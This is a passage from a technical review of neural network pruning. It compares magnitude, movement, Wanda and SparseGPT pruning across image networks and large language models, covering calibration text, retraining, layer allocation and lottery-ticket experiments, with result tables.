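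On a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, however, the gradient score with a single threshold was the best method until about 90% of the weights were gone. At about 94% sparsity, the same score gave accuracies of 88% and 61% with different random seeds, so a single run could easily have ranked the rules in the wrong order.

The starting network also affected the comparison. Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-56 with different learning rates, then pruned both by magnitude. A single threshold for the whole network and separate thresholds for each layer gave similar accuracy on one copy, but the single threshold was better on the other at high sparsity. Reporting the change in accuracy instead of the accuracy itself did not remove the effect of the starting network, because separate thresholds on one copy could appear to beat a single threshold on the other.

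The random control removes about the same share of weights from every layer, so it is a fair comparison for magnitude pruning with a separate threshold for each layer. It differs from magnitude pruning with a single threshold for the whole network in both how many weights it removes from each layer and which ones.

### When change is a better guide than size

Other pruning rules most clearly outperform magnitude on networks already trained on another task. In *Movement Pruning*, Sanh, Wolf and Rush (2020) started with BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of general text, and pruned it while training it further on a specific task such as answering questions. The weights change little during this second stage. Those that were small after general training mostly stay small, so pruning by magnitude removes nearly the same connections whatever the new task is.

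Movement pruning instead keeps weights that move away from zero during the second stage. Apart from a constant, the score of a weight w is

S = −Σ_t (∂L/∂w)_t w_t

where the sum runs over training steps. If a positive weight is being pushed up, or a negative one down, the score rises. If the weight is being pushed towards zero, the score falls.

The score is closely related to magnitude. With plain gradient descent in small steps, each change in the weight is proportional to the negative of the slope. For a weight that stays in the network throughout, the sum is then approximately proportional to

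w_T² − w_0²

where w_0 and w_T are its values at the start and end of the second stage. Suppose one weight shrinks from 0.50 to 0.40 and another grows from 0.05 to 0.15. Magnitude keeps the first, because 0.40 is larger than 0.15. Movement keeps the second, because its square rises by 0.02 while the other's falls by 0.09.

If every weight started at zero, the two rules would give the same ranking. This suggests why magnitude can work well in a network trained from small random weights and badly in one that starts from another task's weights. A weight's size mostly reflects training on the current task in the first network, but training on the earlier task in the second.

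Sanh and colleagues gave each method the same number of updates and used the same cubic schedule for magnitude and movement pruning. Soft movement pruning, a variant, keeps every weight whose score is above a fixed threshold and uses a penalty to lower the scores. The question-answering results are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other results are accuracies.

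| Task | Full model | Weights kept | Magnitude | Movement | Soft movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 88.1 | 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Question answering | 88.1 | 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| Inference between sentences | 84.5 | 10% | 77.8 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Inference between sentences | 84.5 | 3% | 68.9 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| Detecting duplicate questions | 91.4 | 10% | 78.8 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
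| Detecting duplicate questions | 91.4 | 3% | 72.1 | 85.6 | 89.3 |

Magnitude was the best method when more than 70% of the weights remained, but it fell far behind at high sparsity. L0 regularisation also beat it, scoring 73.3 on question answering with 3% of the weights. L0 regularisation had done worse than magnitude at high sparsity in Gale and colleagues' Transformer, which was trained from scratch. This difference fits the idea that the earlier training makes magnitude a poor guide, although the models and tasks also differ.

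How the kept weights are divided among layers explains little of the gap between magnitude and movement pruning. Sanh and colleagues tested both rules in two ways, keeping the same share of weights in every matrix or ranking all the model's weights together. The choice made little difference. For movement pruning with 3% of the weights kept on question answering, it changed the score by at most 2.3 points, while the gap between the rules was 21.8 points. Movement pruning therefore chose better connections within each matrix, at least when the network keeps training as it is pruned.

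### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*One Shot vs. Iterative* (Janusz, Wojnar and colleagues, 2025) compared magnitude with two other scores, one based on the slope of the loss and the other on its curvature. The rules' performance differed at lower sparsity but was about equal above 90%. The paper recommends magnitude at those higher sparsities because it takes the least computation.

They also tested one-shot and iterative pruning with the same total number of retraining epochs. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, one-shot pruning was better up to about 80% sparsity, and iterative pruning was better beyond that. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result on AlexNet, where repeated pruning raised the sparsity limit from 80% to 89%. In most of their other tests, they retrained until accuracy stopped improving, so the number of epochs could differ. They also adapted the curvature rule to remove whole structures,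 so the tie above 90% is less certain for individual weights.

For language models, the gap between simple and elaborate rules seems to shrink when the surviving weights are retrained. In *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025) retrain a pruned model one block at a time so that each block's output matches that of the original. This lowered the perplexity of an 8-billion-parameter model at 50% sparsity from 9.14 to 7.68. After retraining, the gap between magnitude pruning and the elaborate rules narrowed as models got larger. They conclude that part of the elaborate rules' advantage came from compensating for the lack of retraining. Every rule removed the same share of weights from each layer, so layer allocation can't explain the narrower gap.

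Qureshi and colleagues' progressive method, published in June 2026, appears to outperform competing methods by a wide margin, but they took the competing methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning those methods. SNIP and GraSP both use gradients of the loss to choose connections before training.

| Network | Sparsity | Progressive method | Rival's published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
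| ResNet-18 | 72.9% | 95.12% | 90.5% (lottery tickets) |
| VGG-like | 97% | 93.13% | about 92.0% (SNIP) |
| VGG-19 | about 98% | 93.44% | 92.19% (GraSP) |
| LeNet-300-100 | 78.9% | 98.88% | about 98.5% (lottery tickets) |
| LeNet-300-100 | 98% | 98.35% | 97.6% (SNIP) |

The largest gap, on ResNet-18, is between networks of very different sizes, so the comparison is unfair. Qureshi and colleagues' network has 11.2 million weights, while the one Frankle and Carbin call ResNet-18 has only about 274,000. Even after pruning, the newer network has about 3 million weights, roughly 11 times as many as the older one had before pruning. Both methods also select weights by magnitude, so the result would not show that one rule is better even if the networks were the same size. The VGG and LeNet results come from single runs, and differences in training could easily account for gaps of about one point.

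Their own control is a more useful comparison. On ResNet-18 at 72.9% sparsity, random pruning reached 92.35% accuracy and magnitude pruning reached 95.08%, compared with 95.27% for the full network. This is a fairly easy level of pruning, since accuracy with magnitude pruning barely changes between 70% and 85% sparsity, but random pruning still lowered accuracy by almost three percentage points relative to the full network.

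However, this gap probably overstates the harm random pruning would do with proper retraining. In the last 20 of the 200 epochs, the learning rate is below 2.5% of its starting value, but the schedule still removes about a fifth of the remaining weights. Removing small weights does little immediate damage, so magnitude pruning hardly needs retraining by then. Random pruning also removes large weights, and the network has almost no chance to recover from losing them. Qureshi and colleagues found that a period of retraining after magnitude pruning added 0.11 points, but they did not test this after random pruning, where it might have added much more.

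### What a tie after retraining means

If two rules give equally accurate networks after retraining, both sets of surviving connections were good enough. It doesn't follow that both rules had identified the important ones, because retraining may have repaired a bad choice. *A Second-Order Perspective on Pruning at Initialization and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) illustrates when this can happen with simple loss surfaces:

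- If the loss is equally curved in every direction, different rules choose similar weights and retraining has little to repair.
- If the curvature differs between weights but they do not interact, magnitude may choose badly and retraining will not help much.
- If the weights interact, retraining can recover much of the loss, because the survivors can take over from the ones removed.

The earlier example of three weights with two near-duplicates is of the last kind. Before retraining, the worst choice was four times as harmful as the best. After ideal retraining, the worst was only about twice as harmful as the best, and the order of the choices had changed. In a slightly noisy test, the three choices might well look equal.

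The longer a pruned network is retrained, the less the result depends on the weights it kept. *Small LLMs* (2026) shows this by pruning a language model from 8 billion parameters to 4 billion and comparing the pruned model with a small model that starts from random weights. With the same amount of training text, the pruned model was better, but its lead narrowed as training went on. The lead was also much smaller when pruning removed 62.5% or 75% of the model instead of half. The experiment did not compare pruning rules, but differences between them could fade with long retraining for the same reason.

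The way pruning is divided among layers can also make different scores perform equally well, or make equally good scores appear to differ. *Prune Once* (2026) separates the effect of this allocation from that of the score in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, at 60% sparsity and without retraining. The baseline score multiplies each weight's magnitude by the size of its input, and the new score is based on variance. Accuracy is measured on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes.

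| Score | Same share removed from every layer | Learned from output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude times input size | 70.28% | 74.29% |
| Variance-based | 74.45% | 75.59% |

The new score beats the old one by 4.17 points when both use the old allocation and by 1.30 points when both use the new one. Changing only the allocation gained 4.01 points, so comparing the old score under the new allocation with the new score under the old allocation would show a difference of only 0.16 points. That comparison could suggest, wrongly, that the choice of connections hardly matters.

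## Comparisons in large language models with little or no retraining

In most of the comparisons so far, researchers retrained the network after pruning it. They usually prune large language models once, without retraining, because retraining takes too many computing resources. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) note in *SparseGPT* that a model with 175 billion weights needs at least five large graphics processors just to run. Retraining needs even more memory, since it also has to store the slopes and the values used to calculate them. *PERP* (2023) links magnitude pruning's earlier success to the fact that retraining afterwards was feasible. Without retraining, the experiments mainly measure how much harm is done by removing the weights.

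### Calibration data

The newer pruning rules for language models need a calibration set, a small sample of text used to measure how large the inputs to each layer are. Frantar and Alistarh use 128 passages of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a collection of web pages, about 262,000 tokens in all. Their software runs the passages through the first layer, records the inputs, prunes the layer, and passes the pruned layer's outputs to the next, so each layer's measurements include the effects of earlier pruning. It removes the same share of weights from every layer except the one that turns tokens into numbers and the one that predicts the next token, which it leaves unpruned.

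Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, a rule that needs very little calibration text. When they used it to remove half the weights of LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, perplexity was 7.46 with one passage of text and 7.26 with 128. With SparseGPT, Frantar and Alistarh's rule, the same increase in text lowered perplexity from 10.22 to 7.26.

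The choice of calibration text can also affect a comparison. Sun and colleagues calibrate on web pages and measure perplexity on Wikipedia articles, while Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Sparsity Whisperer*, use Wikipedia articles for both. For LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity, both papers report a perplexity of 14.89 for magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text. The earlier paper reports 6.42 for Wanda and 6.51 for SparseGPT, and the later one reports 6.31 and 6.09. Calibrating on text similar to the test text probably explains part of the difference, and it would help SparseGPT more because SparseGPT also fits new weight values to the calibration text.

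### Wanda: weight size times input size

Wanda's score for the weight from input j to unit i is

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where X_j lists the values of input j over all the calibration tokens, and ‖X_j‖ is its norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 1 scores 0.5. A weight of 0.05 with an input norm of 50 scores 2.5, so removing the smaller weight changes the unit's total five times as much. Suppose these are two of a unit's four incoming weights and the rule has to remove half:

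| Weight | Input norm | Wanda score | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | keeps | keeps |
| 0.05 | 50 | 2.5 | removes | keeps |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | keeps | removes |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | removes | removes |

If the inputs vary independently around zero, the squared error in the unit's total is the sum of the squared scores of the removed weights. This sum is 6.41 for magnitude pruning and 0.25 for Wanda.

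Wanda compares weights only within a row of the weight table, so every unit loses the same share of its incoming weights. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, this gave a perplexity of 7.26, compared with 7.95 when Sun and colleagues ranked all the weights in a layer together. The square of Wanda's score is the curvature-based saliency of the older methods, but calculated for the error in one unit's total instead of the network's loss, so it ignores how much the loss depends on each unit. This matters less when comparing within a row, because all the weights in a row feed the same unit. In image classifiers, Sun and colleagues found that ranking the whole layer together was slightly better.

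### SparseGPT: repairing each layer

SparseGPT also changes the weights it keeps. For each layer, it looks for a mask M and new weights Ŵ that minimise

‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

which is the squared difference between the layer's old and new outputs on the calibration text. Finding the best mask and weights together is too hard for a large layer, so Frantar and Alistarh use an approximation based on Optimal Brain Surgeon. The curvature of this error is H = XXᵀ (up to a constant). It depends only on the inputs, so at first it is the same for every row. But once the rows have different masks, the exact correction would need a separate matrix inverse for each row.

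SparseGPT works through the columns from left to right. When it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights further right in the same row, so all the rows can share one sequence of inverses. It chooses which weights to remove 128 columns at a time, so later choices take account of earlier adjustments. For example, suppose two inputs each have norm 1 and their inner product is 0.9. If SparseGPT removes a weight of 0.3 from the first input, raising the second input's weight by 0.27 reduces the squared error from 0.09 to about 0.017.

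SparseGPT takes around four hours to prune a model with 175 billion weights on a single processor. Wanda is much faster, scoring the weights of LLaMA-7B in 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

SparseGPT differs from magnitude pruning both in how it chooses which weights to remove and in repairing the ones it keeps. Sun and colleagues tested these differences separately on LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity. With no repair and all the weights in a layer ranked together, perplexity was 17.29 for magnitude, 7.91 for SparseGPT's score and 7.95 for Wanda's. Repairing the remaining weights after magnitude pruning lowered its perplexity only to 12.56. At this sparsity, the choice of weights matters more than this kind of repair. Repair becomes valuable when more weights are removed. At 70% sparsity, it lowered Wanda's perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65.

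### The results from 2023

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods on several families of models:

| Model | Perplexity before pruning | Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 50% | 17.29 | 7.26 | 7.22 |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 60% | about 600 | 10.66 | 10.51 |
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 80% | about 100,000 | about 5,000 | about 200 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 50% | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
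| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 60% | 9.34 | 5.83 | 5.82 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 80% | about 20,000 | about 2,000 | 32.80 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 20% | about 9,000 | 10.07 | 10.10 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 50% | about 10,000 | 11.42 | 11.19 |

Wanda and SparseGPT were almost equal up to 60% sparsity. SparseGPT was far better at 80%, but no method left a useful model at that level. The best perplexity at 80% was 25.86, from a model that had 70 billion weights before pruning. The unpruned LLaMA-7B has a much better perplexity with half as many weights as that model had left.

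Magnitude pruning did badly on LLaMA-7B, and it ruined OPT-13B after removing only a fifth of that model's weights. Frantar and Alistarh found that it could remove about 10% of OPT-175B's weights and about 30% of BLOOM-176B's without serious damage. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning lowered OPT-175B's average accuracy on five tasks from 70.3% to 31.1%. SparseGPT reached 70.5% at the same sparsity, which shows that half the weights were expendable and that magnitude pruning had removed the wrong half.

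Once perplexity is so high that a model no longer works, its exact value means little. For OPT-2.7B pruned by magnitude to 50% sparsity, Frantar and Alistarh report a perplexity of 265 and Sun and colleagues report about 9,000, even though magnitude pruning involves no random sampling.

The tables also omit random removal at the same sparsity, the most important control for judging magnitude itself. *PERP* cites earlier work in which magnitude pruning of language models was no better than random pruning at higher sparsity. At 50% sparsity, though, magnitude pruning was much better than some more elaborate rules. Sun and colleagues adapted four scores based on the slope of the loss, including movement pruning, which gave perplexities from 89 to 349 on LLaMA-7B, compared with 17.29 for magnitude.

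### Newer models

Kong and colleagues ran the same comparison on models released up to 2025. These are their results for the 2:4 pattern, which removes half the weights. The task score is an average over six benchmarks.

| Model | Perplexity before pruning | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Task score, magnitude | Task score, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 8.32 | 7.79 | 6.69 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
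| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.84 | 765 | 18.87 | 11.19 | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.64 | about 1,100 | 7.84 | 6.78 | 39.3 | 56.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.95 | 13.49 | 9.64 | 7.47 | 42.1 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.51 | 754 | 11.33 | 9.04 | 31.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.95 | 121 | 8.81 | 7.80 | 41.6 | 56.7 |

Magnitude pruning therefore still fails on most, but not all, of the newer models. Its task score was slightly higher than Wanda's on Mistral 7B and equal to Wanda's on Llama 2 13B, though its perplexity was higher on both.

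SparseGPT had clearly lower perplexity than Wanda here, unlike in 2023, although the calibration text may have helped it. Its advantage also grows with sparsity. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity at 50% sparsity was 6.92 with Wanda and 7.00 with SparseGPT, but at 70% it was 77 with Wanda and 28 with SparseGPT.

### Are a few very large inputs to blame?

The usual explanation for magnitude pruning's failure in language models is that a few input channels (positions in the list of numbers that a layer receives) carry far larger values than the rest. Sun and colleagues cite work by Dettmers and colleagues, who found channels with values about 100 times larger than normal in models with more than roughly 6 billion weights. Setting these channels to zero badly damaged the models. A small weight on such a channel can contribute more than a large weight elsewhere, but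 magnitude pruning removes the small one. The super weight in Llama-7B is an extreme case because it multiplies an unusually large input.

A test on LLaMA-7B supports part of this explanation. Sun and colleagues ranked weights by magnitude only against others on the same input channel, and removed half of each group. Weights in each group share an input, so differences in input size cannot affect the ranking. Perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86, which closes about 84% of the gap between magnitude and Wanda without calibration data. Ranking by magnitude within each output row helped less, giving 13.41. Most of the damage on this model therefore came from comparing weights across channels with different input sizes.

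The 2:4 pattern gives a further hint that the way weights are grouped matters. Magnitude pruning of Llama 3.1 405B gave a perplexity of 10.55 with the pattern and 40.27 when it could remove any half of each layer's weights. A rule that ranked weights well should do worse with the pattern, because it allows fewer masks than unstructured pruning. But the pattern compares only four neighbouring weights in a row, so every unit keeps exactly half of its incoming weights, whereas a ranking across the whole layer can remove nearly all the weights of some units. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pattern did worse, with a perplexity of 765 compared with 151 without it.

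Extremely large channels do not seem to be the main reason magnitude pruning fails, because it also fails on small models, and those channels are supposed to appear only at about 6 billion weights. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning raised the perplexity of OPT-125M from 27.66 to 193 in experiments by Frantar and Alistarh, and to about 7,000 in those by Sun and colleagues. Wanda raised it only to 38.96. Differences in input size thus seem to matter even in models too small to have such channels.

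The larger LLaMA-2 models are also hard to explain this way. They are well above the size at which the large channels appear, but magnitude pruning did less damage as the models grew. At 50% sparsity, perplexity was 14.89 with 7 billion weights, 6.37 with 13 billion and 4.98 with 70 billion. Perhaps the larger models have more weights to spare. OPT did not follow this pattern, since magnitude pruning ruined it at nearly every size. A direct test of the channel explanation would be to measure how unequal the input channels are in Mistral, Qwen, OPT and LLaMA, and check whether magnitude pruning does worst where they are most unequal.

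Sun and colleagues also tested two image classifiers, one of them a transformer, and found that multiplying weight size by input size worked better than weight size alone, especially at 70% and 80% sparsity.

The size of an input is also an incomplete guide, because an input that is large but nearly constant does little to help a unit tell one token from another. Kong and colleagues replace input size with how much the input changes between tokens, in two of the three weight matrices in each transformer block's feed-forward part. For LLaMA-2-7B at 65% sparsity, this lowered perplexity from 18.81 with Wanda to 14.61. Making the same replacement in the third matrix made perplexity slightly worse.

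### What brief retraining repairs

Even a small amount of retraining can substantially improve many of these models. When Sun and colleagues pruned LLaMA-7B to 50% sparsity and fine-tuned it for one day, perplexity fell from 17.29 to 12.43 with magnitude pruning and from 7.26 to 6.28 with Wanda, narrowing the gap from about 10 points to about 6. In a longer run of up to three days on four processors, the Wanda model reached 5.98, compared with 5.68 for the unpruned model.

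The block-by-block retraining that Wagner and colleagues use is much cheaper. It took 1.4 hours for a model with 8 billion weights, whereas retraining the whole model through small added matrices took 19 hours and 64 times as much text to reach the same perplexity. These are their results for the 2:4 pattern, with 256 passages of calibration text:

| Model | Magnitude, before → after | Wanda, before → after | SparseGPT, before → after |
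|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.09 → 10.06 | 9.90 → 6.98 | 9.14 → 7.01 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 7.37 → 7.04 | 7.71 → 6.22 | 7.62 → 6.39 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 6.23 → 4.60 | 5.02 → 4.56 | 5.22 → 4.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27,844 → 23.07 | 22.10 → 12.59 | 16.17 → 12.92 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5,975 → 10.18 | 15.98 → 9.60 | 13.02 → 9.69 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 38.34 → 6.31 | 37.52 → 6.50 | 7.11 → 6.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 226 → 5.93 | 5.99 → 5.86 | 6.83 → 6.39 |

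Qwen-2.5-7B produced nonsense after magnitude pruning, but after retraining it was almost as good as with Wanda. On the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, magnitude pruning gave the lowest perplexity of the three methods after retraining. The weights it kept were clearly good enough for retraining to work, even though removing the others had severely damaged both models at first.

Retraining did not close the gap on every model. Magnitude was still about three points behind on LLaMA-2-7B and more than ten points behind on Qwen-2.5-3B. On LLaMA-2-13B, magnitude had the lowest perplexity of the three methods before retraining and the highest afterwards. Its accuracy on a set of tasks was already the lowest before retraining, at 49.9% compared with 53.7% for Wanda, so perplexity may have understated the damage. As in the image networks, the damage right after removal does not reliably predict the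 damage that remains after retraining.

The results of retraining depend heavily on how much of the model is adjusted at once. Wagner and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3-8B with Wanda, which gave a perplexity of about 22. Retraining each weight table separately lowered this only to 19.2, while retraining a whole transformer block at a time lowered it to 10.3. The separately retrained tables matched their original outputs well when their inputs came from the unpruned model, but in the pruned model, small errors accumulated from one table to the next. SparseGPT also repairs one table at a time, so its built-in repair is no substitute for retraining a block.

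### Sparing the more sensitive layers

The experiments above remove the same share of weights from every layer. Two recent papers instead try to predict which layers should be pruned less. *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026) bases the prediction on the 99th percentile of each layer's input activations, the value that only the largest 1% exceed. It prunes a layer less if this value is high, but keeps every layer's sparsity within five percentage points of the target. The printed formula prunes layers with high values more, presumably because of a sign error. *PALS* scores the weights by magnitude times average input size.

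At 50% sparsity, Jamshidi and Shvets's method lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity from 12.92 to 10.96 on average. It made almost no difference for LLaMA-3-8B (10.48 and 10.45) and none for Mistral-7B (6.31 both times). They suggest that computation is spread more evenly across layers in the newer models, either because of the models' design or because they were trained on more text, but these explanations cannot be distinguished with their experiments.

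The large gain on LLaMA-2 is doubtful. Their perplexity for ordinary Wanda, 12.92, is about twice the 6.42 that Sun and colleagues found, and even the improved 10.96 is much worse than that earlier result. Their figures for magnitude and SparseGPT are also two to three times higher than in the earlier paper. They rank weights across the whole layer instead of within rows, but that raised perplexity by less than one point when Sun and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-7B. Perplexity also varied by about 0.4 between runs of Wanda that differed only in how the software broke ties, even though exact ties should be rare. Something else in the setup probably hurt the LLaMA-2 model, and the new allocation may have partly made up for it.

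Kang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Pruning Discovery for Large Language Models*, predict a layer's sensitivity from the sizes of its weights. They calculate the skewness of the magnitudes:

γ = (1/n) Σ ((|w_i| − m)/s)³

where n is the number of weights in the layer, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of their magnitudes. Cubing gives the largest weights most of the influence, so γ is high when a layer has a few weights far larger than the rest. In LLaMA-7B, the layers with higher skewness tended to be more sensitive to pruning. When the other layers were at 70% sparsity, pruning one highly skewed layer to the same level raised perplexity from 45 to 95.

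Kang and colleagues then removed fewer weights from the skewed layers. At 60% sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, this lowered perplexity from 9.71 to 8.89 with Wanda and from 9.58 to 7.69 with SparseGPT. Ranking the whole model's weights together by Wanda's score raised perplexity above 10,000 on LLaMA-7B at only 30% sparsity, whereas in image networks a single threshold for the whole network had often worked better.

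These results suggest that weight sizes are useful for choosing which layers to spare, even where they are a poor guide to individual connections. Kang and colleagues also say that a skewed layer is fragile because of its few very large weights, but they have not shown this. Wanda would usually keep those weights anyway, and skewed layers may be sensitive for another reason, such as their position in the model. Comparing layers at similar depths, or removing only the largest weights from each, would be a better test.

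### Whether this refutes magnitude

Wanda is equivalent to magnitude pruning after the layer's inputs are rescaled to the same norm. Dividing each input by its norm and multiplying the weights on that input by the same number gives every input a norm of 1 without changing the layer's output. The weight of 0.05 from the earlier example becomes 2.5. Removing the smallest weights in each row then removes exactly the weights that Wanda would remove. The failures are therefore evidence against comparing raw weights whose inputs have different scales, as the theory predicts, but they do not show that a weight's size is irrelevant once the inputs are on the same scale.

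Wanda also needs the size of the weight to choose individual connections. If it ranked a unit's connections by input size alone, the order would be the same for every unit, and the rule would delete whole input channels. Frantar and Alistarh point out that removing entire columns of weights damages a network much more than removing scattered weights. Kang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, propose pruning rules, and the score they found this way also multiplies a weight's magnitude by a measure of its input.

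Retraining is a separate but weaker argument for raw magnitude. It nearly eliminated the differences between rules in the largest models that Wagner and colleagues tested, but magnitude often remained well behind in the smaller ones. The connections that magnitude removed from the smaller models were harder to replace, so the harm from ignoring the inputs remained after retraining.

Magnitude adjusted for input size ignores how weights interact, which is one reason Wanda falls behind SparseGPT at high sparsity. Among weights on the same input channel, Wanda and SparseGPT's selection rule both reduce to plain magnitude, but Kong and colleagues found a small improvement even there. They measured each input only on the pairs of tokens that a particular unit separates most strongly, so the same input could have a different measure for each unit. For LLaMA-2-7B at 65% sparsity, using a separate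 measure for each unit instead of one for all units lowered perplexity from 14.61 to 13.17.

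## Lottery-ticket experiments: can the surviving connections be trained alone?

In the comparisons so far, the surviving weights had trained alongside weights that were later pruned. Lottery-ticket experiments remove that benefit by resetting the surviving weights and training them alone.

### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a network contains a subnetwork with far fewer weights that, when trained alone from its original starting values, is at least as accurate as the full network and needs no more training steps. Finding one such subnetwork confirms the hypothesis for that network, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor.

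Frankle and Carbin also conjecture, but did not test, that gradient descent trains a large network by finding a subnetwork with lucky starting weights and training that. This would explain why large networks are easier to train than small ones, since they contain many more subnetworks. For example, doubling a set of 10 weights to 20 raises the number of five-weight subsets from 252 to 15,504.

Finding a winning ticket shows that the subnetwork can learn alone. This does not confirm the conjecture, because the full network may have learned in a different way that also depended on the other weights.

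### The LeNet experiment

Frankle and Carbin first tested the hypothesis on LeNet-300-100, removing about 20% of the remaining weights per round and averaging results over five trials. They measured learning speed by the step at which the loss on held-out images was lowest, which is where early stopping would end training.

| Weights left | Subnetwork compared with the full network |
|---|---|
| 51.3% | Learns faster and is more accurate |
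| 21.1% | Stops 38% sooner, the largest gain in speed |
| 13.5% | More than 0.3 points more accurate |
| 3.6% | About the same speed and accuracy |
| 2.9% | Less accurate |

The control experiment kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights, three times per ticket. With 21% of the weights left, the reinitialised network took 2.51 times as long as the winning ticket to reach its lowest held-out loss, and was half a percentage point less accurate. If the full network takes 100 steps, the ticket takes 62 and the reinitialised network about 156. The accuracy gap is sizeable for this task, since the full network gets only about 2% of the images wrong. The two pruned networks have identical connections, so the difference must come from their starting weights.

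The ticket's advantage is that it classifies new images more accurately. Every network with at least 5% of its weights left, including the reinitialised ones, eventually classified all the training images correctly.

Removing all the chosen weights at once also produced winning tickets. These were more accurate than the full network when between about 5% and 95% of the weights remained, but repeated pruning gave faster and more accurate networks at small sizes.

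Frankle and Carbin found that the tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did. This contradicts one possible explanation for the tickets' success, that their weights started close to their final values and so the tickets had little left to learn. The difference in movement is partly a by-product of keeping large weights, which tend to be the ones that moved furthest.

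### Small convolutional networks

The results were more striking on Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6, small networks with two, four and six convolutional layers that were trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Weights in full | Largest gain in speed | Largest gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 3.5 times, with 8.8% left | 3.4 points, with 4.6% left |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 3.5 times, with 9.2% left | 3.5 points, with 11.1% left |
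| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 2.5 times, with 15.1% left | 3.3 points, with 26.4% left |

The tickets from Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 all stayed more accurate than the full networks as long as more than 2% of the weights were left. Some of the gain probably came from less overfitting, but pruning still helped when the networks were trained with dropout, a common remedy for overfitting. Dropout raised the full networks' accuracy by 2.1 to 3.0 points, and pruning then added up to 2.3 points for Conv-2, 4.6 for Conv-4 and 4.7 for Conv-6.

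Reinitialising did less harm here than on LeNet. At moderate sparsity, Conv-2 and Conv-4 kept their accuracy with new random weights, or improved slightly. Frankle and Carbin suggest that the mask alone may help. Having fewer weights, whichever ones remain, could also help a network that overfits.

### The learning-rate problem

The method worked less reliably on deeper networks. When Frankle and Carbin trained VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, at its usual learning rate of 0.1, the pruned networks did no better with their original starting weights than with new ones. At a rate of 0.01, the original weights helped again, and the pruned networks stayed within one percentage point of the full network's accuracy with as few as 3.5% of the weights left.

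Warm-up, or raising the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, made it possible to find winning tickets at the higher rate. With 10,000 steps of warm-up, VGG-19 had winning tickets with as little as 1.5% of its weights. The small residual network needed both 20,000 steps of warm-up and a lower rate of 0.03 to have winning tickets, which then had as little as 11.8% of its weights. The researchers found none for this network at the standard rate of 0.1.

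The lower learning rate matters because it makes the full network less accurate, so matching the full network at that rate is not a strong result. The residual network's best tickets reached 89.5% accuracy at a rate of 0.01, while the full network reached 90.5% at 0.1.

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) pruned two networks by magnitude in one shot, then trained the surviving connections both from their original starting weights and from new random ones. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over five runs.

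| Network | Weights left | Rate 0.1, original weights | Rate 0.1, new weights | Rate 0.01, original weights | Rate 0.01, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 93.76 | | 92.69 | |
| VGG-16 | 20% | 93.74 | 93.72 | 92.75 | 92.07 |
| VGG-16 | 5% | 93.18 | 93.05 | 92.58 | 91.83 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 93.48 | | 91.06 | |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 91.83 | 91.69 | 90.92 | 89.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 88.75 | 88.59 | 87.76 | 87.20 |

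At a learning rate of 0.01, the original weights were better by 0.6 to 1.2 points. At 0.1, the difference was at most 0.16 points, which is within the variation between runs. In every row, new weights at the higher rate also beat the original weights at the lower rate. Someone who only wanted an accurate sparse network would therefore choose the higher rate and ignore the original weights. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with iterative pruning. When they removed whole filters, the original weights did not help at either rate.

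They suggest that a small learning rate leaves the trained weights close to where they started, which would make the starting values more informative. This is plausible, though Frankle and Carbin's finding that tickets' weights move unusually far is some evidence against it.

These results seriously challenge the method, but they challenge the hypothesis less. At a learning rate of 0.1, the pruned ResNet-50 was at least 1.6 points below the full network with either set of starting weights, so the search had not found a winning ticket. VGG-16 matched the full network with 20% of its weights, but so many were left that their starting values made no difference. Frankle and Carbin agree that networks like this can lose up to 80% of their weights and still train from new random values. They argue that the starting weights become essential when more weights are removed, as in the VGG-19 tickets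 that kept only 1.5%.

### What the mask contributes with new weights

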